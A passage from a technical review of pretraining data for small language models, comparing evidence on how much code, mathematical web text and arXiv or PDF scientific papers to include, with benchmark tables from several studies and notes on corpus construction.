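The team replaced part of the ordinary mathematics with these texts, keeping mathematics at the same share of the mixture. The average mathematics score rose by 17.56%, with gains of 23.2% on MATH, 30.1% on a test of college mathematics and 47.8% on OlympiadBench. Scores on easier problems fell, with GSM8K down 6.3%. Programming scores fell by only about 1%.

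The gain requires no extra tokens and takes no room from other domains, which is encouraging for a builder with a limited budget. It is less clear that the code-like structure caused the gain, because the selected texts were also much longer and contained more worked steps, and the experiment had no comparison group of equally long, detailed solutions without that structure. The team tested only one replacement level, so the best amount is unknown. The scaffold result was also not replicated at 1 or 5 billion parameters, since the appendix checks cover only the removal of code and mathematics.

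It also does not prove that text mixing code and language caused the earlier gains in reasoning. Testing that would require removing the mixed text while keeping the pure code, but every model in the removal experiments was trained on the mixed text.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from what each team counted as code and what the training data without code still contained. Aryabumi and colleagues removed GitHub and StackExchange from their ordinary text, so the first code they added was almost the only programming material in the data. Zhao and colleagues added pure code to data that already included a whole domain of notebooks and programming questions. If the first few percent of a domain bring most of the benefit, adding code should help less in the second design.

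Another experiment by Aryabumi and colleagues supports this reading. Replacing 15% of a training set made up only of program files with GitHub issues, StackExchange threads and notebooks improved reasoning by 6.3% but reduced programming performance by 9.4%. Replacing 20% with markup, such as web page source and formatted documentation, improved reasoning by 2.8%. However, these models were trained without ordinary text, so almost any prose might have helped them.

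The effect of adding code also depends on what it displaces. When Zhao and colleagues removed code, the share of every other domain grew, including mathematics. If code had filled 20% of the mixture and mathematics 10%, removing the code would have raised mathematics to 12.5%, a quarter more mathematical text. Some of the improvement in mathematics must come from this increase. The paper does not give the actual share of code, so nobody can calculate how much, or say at what share the harm begins. A builder who makes room for code by cutting web text rather than mathematics may lose less mathematical ability than the reported result would suggest.

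In the experiments of Petty and colleagues, code may have helped arithmetic because it was probably the best source of numbers and symbols in the mixture. The only other ingredient was English web text. When a mixture includes proper mathematical text, code adds less and can displace better data.

Differences in the ordinary text could help explain why 25% code was harmless to reasoning in 2024 and harmful in SmolLM3. The 2024 text came from SlimPajama, an older and less selective collection than SmolLM3's FineWeb-Edu and DCLM, and replacing better text with code does more harm. No one has tested this explanation by mixing the same shares of code into both sets of text.

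The results conflict partly because the studies used different benchmarks. The reasoning average that improved at 25% code excluded factual questions, on which scores fell slightly. The scores that fell for Hugging Face were on tests of knowledge and common sense. Nearly every study here found that high shares of code lowered knowledge scores. The pooled models, the SmolLM3 tests and both 2026 papers all suggest that code lowers HellaSwag scores too.

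Model size does not explain the remaining disagreement. If small models suffered more from competition between domains, 25% code should have hurt the 470-million-parameter models more than the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3, but the opposite happened. Although the studies differ in too many other ways for this to refute the idea, it leaves the difference between Zhao and colleagues' 1- and 5-billion-parameter models as the only direct evidence here that code hurts smaller models more.

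### What share each aim justifies

No experiment compared these aims side by side, so the ranges below are judgements based on the evidence above. They cover only program files, not tutorials or notebooks.

| Main use of the model | Reasonable share of code |
|---|---|
| Ordinary language only | 0–8% |
| General use with some programming | about 10% |
| Programming and language equally | 15–25% |
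| Mostly programming | 50% or more |

A builder who is certain that nobody will ask the model to program can leave program files out. The best evidence for including them anyway is the 8% optimum reported by Liu and colleagues, which rests on pooled models and very short runs. Few builders are that certain, though, and including a few percent of code in case users do ask for programs displaces little other data.

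About 10% code suits a general-purpose small model. Hugging Face found no benefit to language performance at that level, but the model gains programming ability it would otherwise almost entirely lack. Between 15 and 25%, programming keeps improving, but losses on language tests become likely. A model of around 1 billion parameters should probably stay near the lower end, given how much knowledge the smallest model lost in the removal experiment.

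A mixture with 50% code suits a model meant mainly for programming. Aryabumi and colleagues found that a model trained with that share still reasoned slightly better than a text-only model, but scored about 15% lower on world knowledge. Above that share, programming improves more slowly and everything else gets worse faster.

If a mixture already contains mathematical text, program files are not worth adding just to improve the model's mathematics. Worked solutions with clear steps are a more promising use of the same tokens. Explanations that combine code with prose are worth keeping even if the model will not be used for programming.

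Improving the quality of code can also help more than increasing its share of the data. Aryabumi and colleagues replaced a tenth of the data in a code-only model with synthetic Python problems whose solutions had passed formal checks. They had only 3.2 billion tokens of these, so the model trained on them about six times. Programming scores rose by 44.9% and language reasoning by 9%, with no increase in the total amount of code.

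## Mathematics: quality, supply and share

Mathematical text is hard to replace with other data. When Zhao, Fang and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model without it, the model could solve almost none of the problems in the MATH benchmark. Yet most general mixtures give mathematics only a few percent of early training, largely because good mathematical text is scarce.

### The supply limit

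Hugging Face gave mathematics 3% of the first stage of SmolLM3's training, split equally between FineMath's higher-rated pages (34 billion tokens) and a similar collection, InfiWebMath (20.5 billion). The team expected the stage to last 8 to 9 trillion tokens, so 3% came to 240 to 270 billion, or 4.4 to 5 passes over the roughly 54 billion available. A larger share would have meant more than five passes. The equal split resulted in about six passes over InfiWebMath and fewer than four over FineMath.

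If a training run of $D$ tokens makes at most $E$ passes over $U$ tokens of mathematics, mathematics can make up at most $EU/D$ of the training tokens. The table gives this maximum share for three pools of text, with $E = 5$.

| Mathematics available | Budget of 100 billion | 1 trillion | 9 trillion | 23 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion tokens | 50% | 5% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| 54 billion tokens | no limit | 27% | 3% | 1.2% |
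| 133 billion tokens | no limit | 67% | 7% | 2.9% |

The mathematics shares in SmolLM3 (3%) and Olmo 3 (2.6%) are therefore poor guides for someone training on 100 billion tokens. At that size, the drawback of adding mathematics is that it displaces other text.

Much larger collections have appeared since, but the biggest training runs have grown too. The model in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) used two newer collections totalling 161 billion tokens. Four passes over both made up only 2.8% of its first training phase, which implies a phase of about 23 trillion tokens.

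Smaller training runs can give mathematics a larger share before they have to repeat data. In *daVinci-LLM*, Qin, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 8 trillion tokens and had about 456 billion tokens of mathematics for the first stage. They grouped mathematics with science books and papers, and the whole group made up 22% of the first 4 trillion tokens. If they sampled these sources in proportion to size, mathematics alone made up about 8%, with no repetition. *K2-V2* (2025) pooled about 344 billion tokens of mathematics from five open collections.

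These totals overstate the variety of the data because the collections often contain different versions of the same pages. Licences also restrict the supply. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes rebuilding one mathematical corpus from scratch because a Llama model had rewritten the original, and Llama's terms might have conflicted with an open-source release.

### How a mathematical web corpus is made

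The first step is to find pages of mathematics with a classifier. Mathematics makes up less than 1% of Common Crawl, according to *Nemotron-CC-Math* (Karimi Mahabadi, Satheesh and colleagues, 2025), so the classifier must make few mistakes while using little enough compute to run on billions of pages.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MegaMath*, trained a simple text classifier on pages from OpenWebMath, an earlier collection, with random web pages as counterexamples. Its score, which penalises both missed pages and false alarms, was over 90% on pages like its training examples but only 81.8% on research papers, textbooks, Wikipedia and StackExchange. Standardising the text and changing the training examples raised the second score to 98.8%. The team later retrained the classifier on pages from every crawl, because a version developed on one crawl had worked less well on the others.

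Nemotron-CC-Math skipped this step. It took URLs from OpenWebMath, InfiMM-WebMath, FineMath and MegaMath, then fetched about 230 million original pages. This combines the selections of several earlier filters, but it cannot find a page that all of them missed.

The next step is extracting the text without losing the formulas. Web pages store formulas in many formats, including LaTeX, images and the markup language MathML. Ordinary extraction tools often drop them, so "the roots of $x^2 - 5x + 6$ are 2 and 3" may become "the roots of are and". Zhou, Wang and colleagues converted formulas to LaTeX before extracting the text. When they tested this by training a 1-billion-parameter model further on 15 billion tokens, its average on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 22.0 to 23.8.

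Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues built Nemotron-CC-Math by using Lynx, a text-only browser, to lay out each page as a reader would see it. Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter language model, then removed menus and other clutter and rewrote the formulas as LaTeX. Another model graded 100 pages that appear in Nemotron-CC-Math, FineMath, MegaMath and OpenWebMath. Nemotron-CC-Math scored 2.55 out of 3 for preserving mathematics, compared with 2.31 for FineMath and 1.85 for MegaMath. The grader treated Lynx's output as the original, which may have favoured Nemotron-CC-Math. Nemotron-CC-Math scored slightly below FineMath and OpenWebMath on faithfulness, probably because Phi-4 sometimes condensed the text.

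Builders then score the pages for quality. *Data Science and Technology Towards AGI Part I* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes how FineMath's makers extracted 6.5 trillion tokens from 7.1 billion pages and rated the pages on a five-point scale. High scores went to step-by-step reasoning and teaching material, from middle school to early college level. Pages scoring 3 or more held about 0.5% of the extracted tokens, and those scoring 4 or more held 10 billion tokens. Nemotron-CC-Math uses the same classifier, so it also favours clear teaching over advanced mathematics.

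To remove near-duplicates, most teams use MinHash, which gives each document a set of short numerical fingerprints. The fingerprints are divided into $r$ groups of $b$, and two documents count as possible duplicates if they match on every fingerprint in at least one group. For documents that share a fraction $S$ of their short text fragments, the probability of this is

$$P = 1 - (1 - S^{b})^{r}$$

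Zhou, Wang and colleagues chose $b = 10$ and $r = 11$. With these values, documents with 90% overlap match 99% of the time, those with 75% overlap match 47% of the time, and those with 50% overlap match 1% of the time. In tests on pages from 2014, this setting left 26 billion tokens and gave the best average score, 19.4. The strictest setting left 16 billion tokens and scored 17.3, while the loosest left 30 billion and scored 17.6.

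The last step is removing benchmark questions, which people often post on homework sites and forums. MegaMath removed about 0.01% of its documents because they shared 13 consecutive tokens with any of 12 benchmarks. This method misses reworded questions. Nemotron-CC-Math compared documents by meaning instead and removed less than 0.002%, though most of its pages came from collections that others had already checked.

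### Which corpus works best

MegaMath is the largest of these collections, with 371.6 billion tokens: 279 billion of web text, 28.1 billion of code related to mathematics and 64.5 billion of synthetic text. A language model cleaned up MegaMath's best web pages to produce MegaMath-Web-Pro, a subset of 15.1 billion tokens. Nemotron-CC-Math has 133 billion tokens, of which 52 billion scored 4 or more.

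Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues compared the collections by continuing to train an 8-billion-parameter model that had already trained on 9 trillion tokens. The mathematical collections were tested one at a time, each as 30% of the mixture, with the proportions within the other 70% kept fixed. The passes below are calculated from the published sizes.

| Corpus | Further training | Passes | MATH | GSM8K | MMLU |
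|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWebMath | 100 billion | 2.0 | 29.2 | 71.4 | 65.6 |
| MegaMath-Web-Pro | 100 billion | 2.0 | 34.0 | 73.5 | 66.8 |
| FineMath, score 4+ | 100 billion | 3.1 | 35.8 | 76.0 | 66.7 |
| Nemotron-CC-Math, score 4+ | 100 billion | 0.6 | 40.6 | 76.3 | 67.6 |
| OpenWebMath | 300 billion | 6.1 | 34.2 | 76.4 | 65.2 |
| MegaMath-Web | 300 billion | 0.3 | 31.6 | 78.2 | 65.4 |
| FineMath, score 3+ | 300 billion | 2.6 | 34.6 | 79.5 | 67.9 |
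| Nemotron-CC-Math, score 3+ | 300 billion | 0.7 | 44.2 | 80.1 | 68.2 |

Nemotron-CC-Math has a clear lead on MATH, but FineMath nearly matches it on GSM8K. Repetition probably explains little of that lead, since training made at most four passes over FineMath. MegaMath-Web had the largest supply of fresh text but the lowest MATH score in the longer runs, so its size did not make up for weaker filtering.

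The paper also reports a gain of 14.3 points over FineMath on MBPP+, a stricter version of MBPP. But FineMath was 1.4 points ahead on the original MBPP in the same runs, so the gain is hard to interpret as better programming.

The MegaMath team got a different ranking when it trained a 1-billion-parameter model further on 55 billion tokens from each corpus. MegaMath-Web-Pro beat both versions of FineMath by at least 4%, whereas in the NVIDIA test it lost to FineMath on both mathematics benchmarks. The model sizes and mixtures differed, and each team found its own corpus best. FineMath and Nemotron-CC-Math are both reasonable choices for a small model, but the evidence for ranking them comes from a model at least twice as large as any small model.

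Wang, Fu and colleagues tested a newer collection, UltraData-Math, at a more relevant size. They took a 1.2-billion-parameter model already trained on 1.3 trillion tokens and trained it on another 100 billion, 30% of them from one version of the collection. MATH500 is a set of 500 problems from MATH.

| Version of UltraData-Math | Size | MATH500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered by rules | 170 billion | 27.8 | 54.7 |
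| Selected by a classifier | 33 billion | 29.2 | 52.9 |
| Rewritten or generated by models | 88 billion | 37.0 | 61.8 |

Selecting better pages made almost no difference here, but synthetic text helped a lot. It also raised the average on ten English tests by 3.5 points over the rule-filtered version. Nearly half of that gain came from OpenBookQA, which rose by 15.4 points, while HellaSwag barely changed. This weakly supports the paper's claim that better mathematical data improves reasoning in general.

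### Explanations, worked problems and proofs

Mathematical text comes in several forms, and a corpus's name does not always show which ones it contains. *OctoLong* (2026) lists web explanations, generated dialogues, competition problems with step-by-step solutions, and proofs among the sources for one midtraining mixture. It describes a version of MegaMath-Web-Pro as naturally occurring prose, but *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* describes the same dataset as rewritten by a language model.

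Explanatory text introduces notation, defines terms and connects ideas. In the 100-billion-token runs, switching from OpenWebMath to Nemotron-CC-Math raised scores on the science and mathematics part of MMLU from 58.8 to 62.7. Better explanations therefore seem to help with knowledge as well as calculation.

Problem-and-solution pairs teach a model to work through a question to an answer. MegaMath used language models to find such pairs in web pages and fill in missing steps. The pairs mostly improved performance on tasks that resemble them. A 1-billion-parameter model trained further on 5 billion tokens of this data averaged 48.8 on five core mathematics benchmarks, compared with 28.3 after training on FineMath's best pages. On five other tests, which were less directly mathematical or less stable, the gap was smaller, at 23.6 to 19.6.

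Asking for complete solutions raised the core average more than asking for simple explanations did. Pairs refined with a basic prompt brought the average to 39.2. Adding a request for simple explanations raised it to 41.3, and also asking for complete information raised it to 48.8.

Qin and colleagues saw a similar effect in a longer run. Their model scored 22.0 on MATH after training on 6 trillion tokens with no separate question-and-answer data. They then trained it on 2 trillion more tokens. Question-and-answer data made up 30% of the first trillion and 70% of the second, and the score rose to 62.8 before any post-training. They also refined their mathematical web text at the same time. That refinement had raised the MATH score by 7 points in a separate test, so the question-and-answer data does not account for the whole gain.

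Proofs show why a statement must be true, but GSM8K and MATH check only the final answer, so they are poor tests of what a model learns from proofs. None of these experiments measured the effect of proofs separately. The proofs in *OctoLong* are finished arguments that leave out the search for them, so they show little of how someone might find a proof. There is much stronger evidence that worked problems improve GSM8K and MATH scores.

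### How MobileLLM-R1 weighted its datasets

In *MobileLLM-R1*, Zhao, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained models with 140, 360 and 950 million parameters on open data. They wanted to decide how much of each dataset to use without tuning those amounts on benchmarks.

Three steps reduced each dataset to about 10,000 examples. A classifier selected educational text, a language model rated each example's relevance to reasoning, and a final step removed examples with similar meanings. The remaining examples were pooled into three test sets, for code, mathematics and general knowledge.

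Next, they trained models with one dataset left out at a time and measured the loss on each test set. Leaving out FineWeb-Edu raised the loss most on all three test sets, including mathematics. The mathematics test set contained no FineWeb-Edu text, so similarity between the two cannot explain the effect. The code dataset StarCoder also helped mathematics more than OpenWebMath helped code.

To set the weights, the team estimated how much each training example $x$ reduced the loss on a test example $z$. This quantity is called influence:

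$$I(x, z) = \nabla L(z)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(x)$$

The gradients $\nabla L(x)$ and $\nabla L(z)$ show how changes to the model's weights would affect the loss on each example. $H$ describes the curvature of the training loss. A positive score means that training on $x$ should help with $z$. (The formula in the paper has a minus sign, but the team treated positive scores as helpful.) Computing $H^{-1}$ directly is impractical for a language model, so the team used an approximation.

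They trained separate models on code, mathematics and knowledge, and calculated influence at ten checkpoints of each, giving later checkpoints more weight. Adding up the scores gave a combined influence $I(x)$ for every example. The weight of dataset $g$ is then

$$w_g = \frac{\rho_g}{\sum_{g'} \rho_{g'}}, \qquad \rho_g = \frac{1}{N_g}\sum_{x \in g} s_x\, I(x)$$

where $s_x$ is the length of the example and $N_g$ is the number of tokens in the dataset. In other words, $\rho_g$ is the average influence per token, and datasets with averages of 6, 3 and 1 would get 60, 30 and 10% of the mixture. The resulting mixture predicted code, mathematics and general reasoning benchmarks better than equal sampling did.

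The formula does not account for repetition. OpenWebMath, with 12.6 billion tokens by the team's count, received 6.9% of the first 2 trillion training tokens and 23.3% of the next 2 trillion. That is 11 passes and then another 37, whereas Hugging Face had stopped at five. The good final scores show that this much repetition does not necessarily ruin a model, but fresh pages from a larger corpus might have worked better. The paper describes the second phase as a deliberate shift towards reasoning data, so it is unclear how far the formula alone determined these shares.

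For each of two further phases of 100 billion tokens, the team recalculated influence with the current model, dropped examples with negative scores and adjusted the weights. After the second phase, most examples had zero or negative influence, and the team stopped. Selecting the data took about 6,800 GPU hours, or 15% of the project's total. The leave-one-out runs took only about 400 of those hours, so copying them would take less compute than copying the rest.

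The 950-million-parameter model trained on 4.2 trillion tokens, compared with 36 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B. AIME is a difficult high-school mathematics competition.

| Benchmark | MobileLLM-R1 950M | Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| *Before post-training* | | |
| MATH500 | 26.8 | 29.8 |
| GSM8K | 61.6 | 60.9 |
| HumanEval | 46.3 | 30.5 |
| MMLU | 47.4 | 52.4 |
| *After post-training* | | |
| MATH500 | 74.0 | 73.0 |
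| GSM8K | 67.5 | 79.2 |
| AIME 2024 | 15.5 | 11.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 16.3 | 17.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 19.9 | 14.9 |

The two models are about equal in mathematics, and MobileLLM-R1 is better at programming. MobileLLM-R1 has 59% more parameters, so its saving in computation is proportionally smaller than its saving in tokens. By a rough calculation, it still used only about a fifth as much computation as the other model.

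The data weights only partly explain the model's success. In the last two phases, it also learned to imitate the predictions of a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. About 1% of the final phase's data came from the training questions of benchmarks, including GSM8K, ARC and PIQA. These questions teach the model the benchmarks' format, even though they are not the test questions, which weakens the paper's claim to have avoided benchmark data.

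### Gains before and after post-training

Short runs from scratch reveal little about mathematical problem-solving. Wang, Fu and colleagues trained their 1.2-billion-parameter model on 120 billion tokens, 8% of them mathematics, once with all quality levels mixed and once with the best data last. The better version scored 4.2% on MATH500 and about 5% on GSM8K. The same architecture reached 37.0% and 61.8% in their longer experiment, so the low scores reflect the short training and small amount of mathematics more than the model's size.

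With enough training, even very small models improve on GSM8K before post-training. The 140-million-parameter MobileLLM-R1 scored 16.3%, while the 135-million-parameter SmolLM2 scored 1.8%. Performance on harder competition problems depends much more on post-training. The 950-million-parameter MobileLLM-R1's MATH500 score rose from 26.8 to 74.0 after fine-tuning on general instructions and then on millions of long worked solutions in mathematics, science and code. In a test that used only one kind of worked solution, the MATH score was 57.4 with mathematics solutions and 16.2 with code solutions.

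Post-training can also shrink the advantage of a better pretraining mixture. Before post-training, MobileLLM-R1 scored 26.8 on MATH500, while the larger OLMo 2 1B scored 5.2. After Zhao, Chang and colleagues fine-tuned instruction-trained versions of both on the same reasoning data, the scores were 57.8 and 53.0. Among models of about 360 million parameters, the gap stayed wide after fine-tuning, with MobileLLM-R1 at 19.2 and SmolLM2 at 5.2.

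Full post-training may make the smallest models worse at mathematics. GSM8K scores fell from 39.4 to 24.5 for the 360-million-parameter MobileLLM-R1 and from 16.3 to 4.1 for the 140-million-parameter version. The tests before post-training included eight solved examples in the prompt and the tests afterward included none, which could explain part of the drop. The 950-million-parameter model improved despite the same change, so the smaller models may be unable to imitate long worked solutions reliably.

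## LaTeX and scientific papers

Models trained on research papers from arXiv, an online archive, have mostly shown little improvement at solving mathematical problems. The papers would otherwise be an easy way to relieve the shortage of mathematical text, since arXiv has well over a million of them, usually with the LaTeX source, which preserves every formula exactly.

### Two kinds of LaTeX data

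"LaTeX data" can mean the source files of papers, or any text that writes its formulas in LaTeX notation, including web pages, textbooks and worked solutions. As an invented example, the formula for the sum of the first $n$ whole numbers might appear in a paper's source like this:

```latex
Since $\sum_{k=1}^{n} k = \frac{n(n+1)}{2}$, Lemma~\ref{lem:cover} gives
\begin{equation}\label{eq:bound}
  |\cF_n| \le C n^2,
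\end{equation}
which completes the proof.
```

A teaching page might contain the same formula in this form:

```latex
To add the numbers from 1 to 100, write the list forwards and, below it,
backwards. Each of the 100 columns adds up to 101, so twice the sum is
10100 and the sum is 5050. With $n$ in place of 100, this gives
$\sum_{k=1}^{n} k = \frac{n(n+1)}{2}$.
```

A model can learn the notation from either the paper or the teaching page. The paper also shows how authors label equations and refer to earlier results, which matters for a model that will write or edit papers. But it uses the formula without explaining it, and it contains `\cF`, a shorthand the author defined elsewhere. The teaching page shows where the formula comes from and how to calculate with it, which is much closer to what GSM8K and MATH require.

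MATH problems are written in LaTeX, so a model needs to know the notation to read them. It can learn it from web collections that preserve formulas, such as FineMath and Nemotron-CC-Math, without seeing any papers.

### Training on papers alone

Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) report the best-known test of arXiv data in *DeepSeekMath*. They took separate copies of a general model with 1.3 billion parameters and trained each further on a different mathematical collection for 150 billion tokens. Two of the collections consist mainly of papers. MathPile has 8.9 billion tokens, more than 85% from arXiv, and ArXiv-RedPajama has 28 billion tokens of LaTeX source without preambles, comments, macros or bibliographies.

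| Further training on | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU-STEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.9 | 3.0 | 19.5 |
| MathPile (mostly papers) | 2.7 | 3.3 | 15.7 |
| ArXiv-RedPajama (papers) | 3.3 | 3.4 | 9.0 |
| OpenWebMath (web pages) | 11.5 | 8.9 | 29.6 |
| Proof-Pile-2 (web pages, papers and code) | 14.3 | 11.2 | 29.2 |
| DeepSeekMath Corpus (web pages) | 23.8 | 13.6 | 33.1 |

Training on the papers in ArXiv-RedPajama had almost no effect on GSM8K and MATH scores, while training on OpenWebMath, which has half as many tokens, raised the GSM8K score about fourfold and the MATH score about threefold. Harm from repetition does not explain the difference, because the model made about 11 passes over OpenWebMath and only five over ArXiv-RedPajama.

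The drop on MMLU-STEM is harder to interpret. Guessing would score 25%, so a model at 9.0% must often have failed to give a usable answer. The test required the model to write out its reasoning first, and training only on papers may have damaged that ability more than the model's scientific knowledge.

Shao and colleagues repeated the test with a 7-billion-parameter model that had already trained on code, using 40 billion tokens of each paper collection. Its GSM8K score fell from 29.0 to 23.6 with MathPile and to 28.1 with ArXiv-RedPajama, and its MATH score fell by about one point with either. On miniF2F, where the model turns informal proofs into formal ones that a computer can check, its score fell from 21.7 to 16.4 with MathPile and to 11.9 with ArXiv-RedPajama.

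Shao and colleagues advise caution about these results because they had not tested larger models, tasks such as turning formal proofs back into ordinary mathematical prose, or papers combined with other data. The lack of tests on combined data matters most for a pretraining mixture, where papers would never be the only data.

Gupta (2026), in *ArXiv-to-Model*, trained a 1.36-billion-parameter model from scratch on raw arXiv sources in mathematics, computer science and theoretical physics. The main run, one of 24, used 52 billion tokens and took an estimated 5,000 to 8,000 GPU hours, or roughly three and a half to five and a half months on two GPUs. The training loss oscillated and levelled off at a high value with 20 GB of text, but fell smoothly with 200 GB. Gupta attributes this difference to the amount of data, but the runs also varied in learning rate, batch settings and preprocessing,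 so the comparison does not isolate the effect of data size.

The final model reached a perplexity of 4.2 on held-out scientific text. This is low partly because LaTeX is full of predictable commands, such as the `\end{equation}` that must follow every `\begin{equation}`. The study shows that one person can train such a model, but it doesn't show whether the model can solve problems, because Gupta ran no benchmarks.

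It is also unclear whether the model was trained only on papers. The text describes pretraining on LaTeX papers alone, but the table of sources lists 80 GB of papers with double weight and 50 GB of OpenWebMath for the same stage. That adds up to 210 GB (2 × 80 + 50), so the "200 GB" may well include the web pages.

### Papers mixed with other text

Google's Minerva models are the main example of success with arXiv data. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) trained general models further on 47.5% arXiv papers, 47.5% mathematical web pages and 5% general text. They selected web pages with formulas in MathJax, a format for displaying mathematics in a browser, and kept the notation when they removed other markup. The smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, trained on 164 billion tokens, including nearly four passes over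 the papers. Its MATH score rose from 1.5% to 14.1%, and its GSM8K score from 4.1% to 16.2%.

Lewkowycz and colleagues didn't train a version without the papers, so the web pages could have produced the whole gain. This is plausible because OpenWebMath, which contains only web pages, greatly improved a much smaller model.

Shao and colleagues tested a mixture at a more relevant size, training a 1.3-billion-parameter model on Proof-Pile-2. By tokens, the mixture was 29% papers, 57% OpenWebMath and 14% mathematical code. The model scored 2.8 points higher on GSM8K and 2.3 points higher on MATH than with OpenWebMath alone. The code, or fewer repetitions of the web pages, could explain the gain, but the substantial share of papers did not cancel the benefit of the web text. The training data for the team's final 7-billion-parameter model also included 10% arXiv papers, despite the poor results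 for papers alone.

Hugging Face warns that training on arXiv papers can hurt performance, especially in smaller models, because the papers are specialised and written in a narrow academic style. The warning cites DeepSeekMath, so it is not independent evidence. DeepSeekMath's experiment also did not clearly show more harm in the smaller model. On GSM8K and MATH, the 1.3-billion-parameter model's scores were already so low that they could hardly fall, and the 7-billion-parameter model showed clearer declines.

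With more moderate use, papers seem to make little difference. Marin, a project that develops language models in public, tested adding arXiv papers near the end of pretraining, as the learning rate fell, and its *Selected Experiment Reports* describe "No major improvement compared to control." In the SmolLM3 tests, adding scientific papers to the web text also did not change the scores.

### Scientific PDFs

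PDFs are a far larger source than LaTeX files. *Olmo 3* collected 238 million PDFs, mainly from academic sites, and kept 108 million after extracting the text and removing duplicates, private information and low-quality documents. Its final pool held 972 billion tokens from PDFs, compared with 21.4 billion from arXiv's LaTeX files.

*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* reports that PDFs make up 12.6% of the Olmo 3 mixture, but that figure comes from a smaller version the Olmo 3 team made for experiments. The table compares each source's share of the available text with its share of the main mixture.

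| Source | Share of the pool | Share of the mixture | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic PDFs | 10.4% | 13.6% | 0.8 |
| LaTeX papers | 0.2% | 0.9% | 2.4 |
| FineMath | 0.4% | 2.6% | 4.5 |

The team's search for a good mixture increased the share of LaTeX papers nearly fourfold and that of FineMath sevenfold. The LaTeX share could have gone higher without exceeding the team's limit on repetition. The search scored mixtures by bits per byte on correct answers. LaTeX papers could improve that score by helping the model predict the notation in those answers, even if it became no better at solving problems.

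The tool used to extract text from PDFs affects how useful that text is for training. *olmOCR* (2025) compares two versions of the same academic papers, one extracted with an older tool and the other with olmOCR, which uses a model to process page images. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 1.3 points higher on average when trained on 50 billion tokens of the olmOCR version than on the same amount of the older version. Most of the gain was on the harder part of ARC and on DROP, a reading test. The comparison shows that cleaner text is better, but not that papers are better than other text.

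Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Darwinism Part I*, ran the most direct test of whether scientific text helps. They trained models of 3 and 7 billion parameters on 930 billion tokens of web text, code and mathematics, leaving out scientific books and papers. They then trained each model on another 600 billion tokens, once on the same mixture and once with half of it replaced by scientific text.

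| Benchmark | 3 billion, without | 3 billion, with | 7 billion, without | 7 billion, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 45.3 | 48.6 | 53.2 | 57.6 |
| MedQA | 31.1 | 33.6 | 38.8 | 45.8 |
| GSM8K | 27.9 | 29.4 | 46.0 | 48.4 |
| MATH | 12.6 | 12.4 | 20.7 | 20.4 |
| PIQA | 77.5 | 77.8 | 79.8 | 79.7 |

Scientific text improved the models' knowledge but did not change their MATH scores, which fits the earlier results for arXiv. The average gain over 19 standard benchmarks was 1.8 points for the smaller model and 2.4 for the larger one, possibly because the larger model had more capacity to store specialised facts.

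These gains depended on heavy processing. When Qin and colleagues used text extracted from PDFs with only ordinary filters, the 3-billion-parameter model did no better than with the original mixture. They then had a language model remove reference lists and page headers and repair broken formulas. The resulting gain of 0.38 points was small enough to be noise. For the papers, they also had a 235-billion-parameter model spell out skipped steps and explain technical terms. With both kinds of processing, the gain reached 1.36 points. Some of that gain may come from knowledge the large model added.

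Few small teams could pay for this processing, but Qin and colleagues released 496 billion tokens of the processed text. They also varied the scientific share of the extra training from 15 to 100%, and the average score across all benchmarks peaked at 50%. The model had already trained on 930 billion tokens of other text, so at that peak scientific text made up only about 20% of the whole run.

### Preparing papers for training

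A LaTeX file begins with a preamble, which loads software packages and sets up the page layout. Most of it is useless to a language model, so builders usually remove it. But the preamble may also define macros, which are an author's own abbreviations. In the invented example above, `\cF` might stand for `\mathcal{F}`, a script letter F. Unless builders replace macros with their definitions throughout the paper before deleting the preamble, the model trains on commands that have no standard meaning.

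Many papers are also split across several files. Gupta checked each archive for damage, joined its LaTeX files, and removed figures, references and formatting commands while keeping the formulas. Small changes to these rules greatly affected how much text remained. Language detection, for instance, rejected valid English papers because they contained so many symbols. Running it on the abstract or on text without formulas is safer.

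Current projects also filter by quality. *Unfolding Scientific Papers into Multi-Turn Generation Trajectories for Continued Pre-Training* (2026) describes using a small model to discard clearly defective arXiv papers, leaving 1.8 million for further pretraining. The filters for fine-tuning data were stricter and included limits on repeated paragraphs and on the density of LaTeX commands.

Another option is to convert papers to Markdown, a simpler markup language, and keep LaTeX only for the formulas. This removes layout commands and makes papers look more like the rest of the training text. Marin's *Dataset Card* lists a collection made from ar5iv, a web version of arXiv. Papers that ar5iv converted without problems supplied 2.7 billion tokens, and those with conversion warnings 19.6 billion, so keeping only the clean conversions would discard 88% of the text. In a separate test, Marin found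 no major difference from mixing several formats of Wikipedia and arXiv text, so format probably doesn't justify many test runs.

Formulas also take up many tokens. A tokenizer designed for ordinary prose may split `\frac{n(n+1)}{2}` into a dozen or more pieces, so less of a proof fits into the model's context window. A tokenizer trained on papers could store common commands as single tokens, but a larger vocabulary needs more parameters. An extra 10,000 tokens would add about 41 million parameters to a model like Gupta's, which represents each token with 2,048 numbers and has separate tables for input and output. Gupta experimented with custom tokenizers but chose an existing design, mainly for stability and compatibility. The standard tokenizer is the sensible choice for a general model trained on only a little LaTeX.

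The length of the training window also matters. The papers in Qin and colleagues' collection average 13,700 tokens, and extending the window from 4,096 to about 32,000 tokens eventually raised the average score by 0.8 points. Gupta cut the text into sequences of 768 tokens to speed up training, which must have separated many proofs from the definitions they rely on.

### When a LaTeX share is worth including

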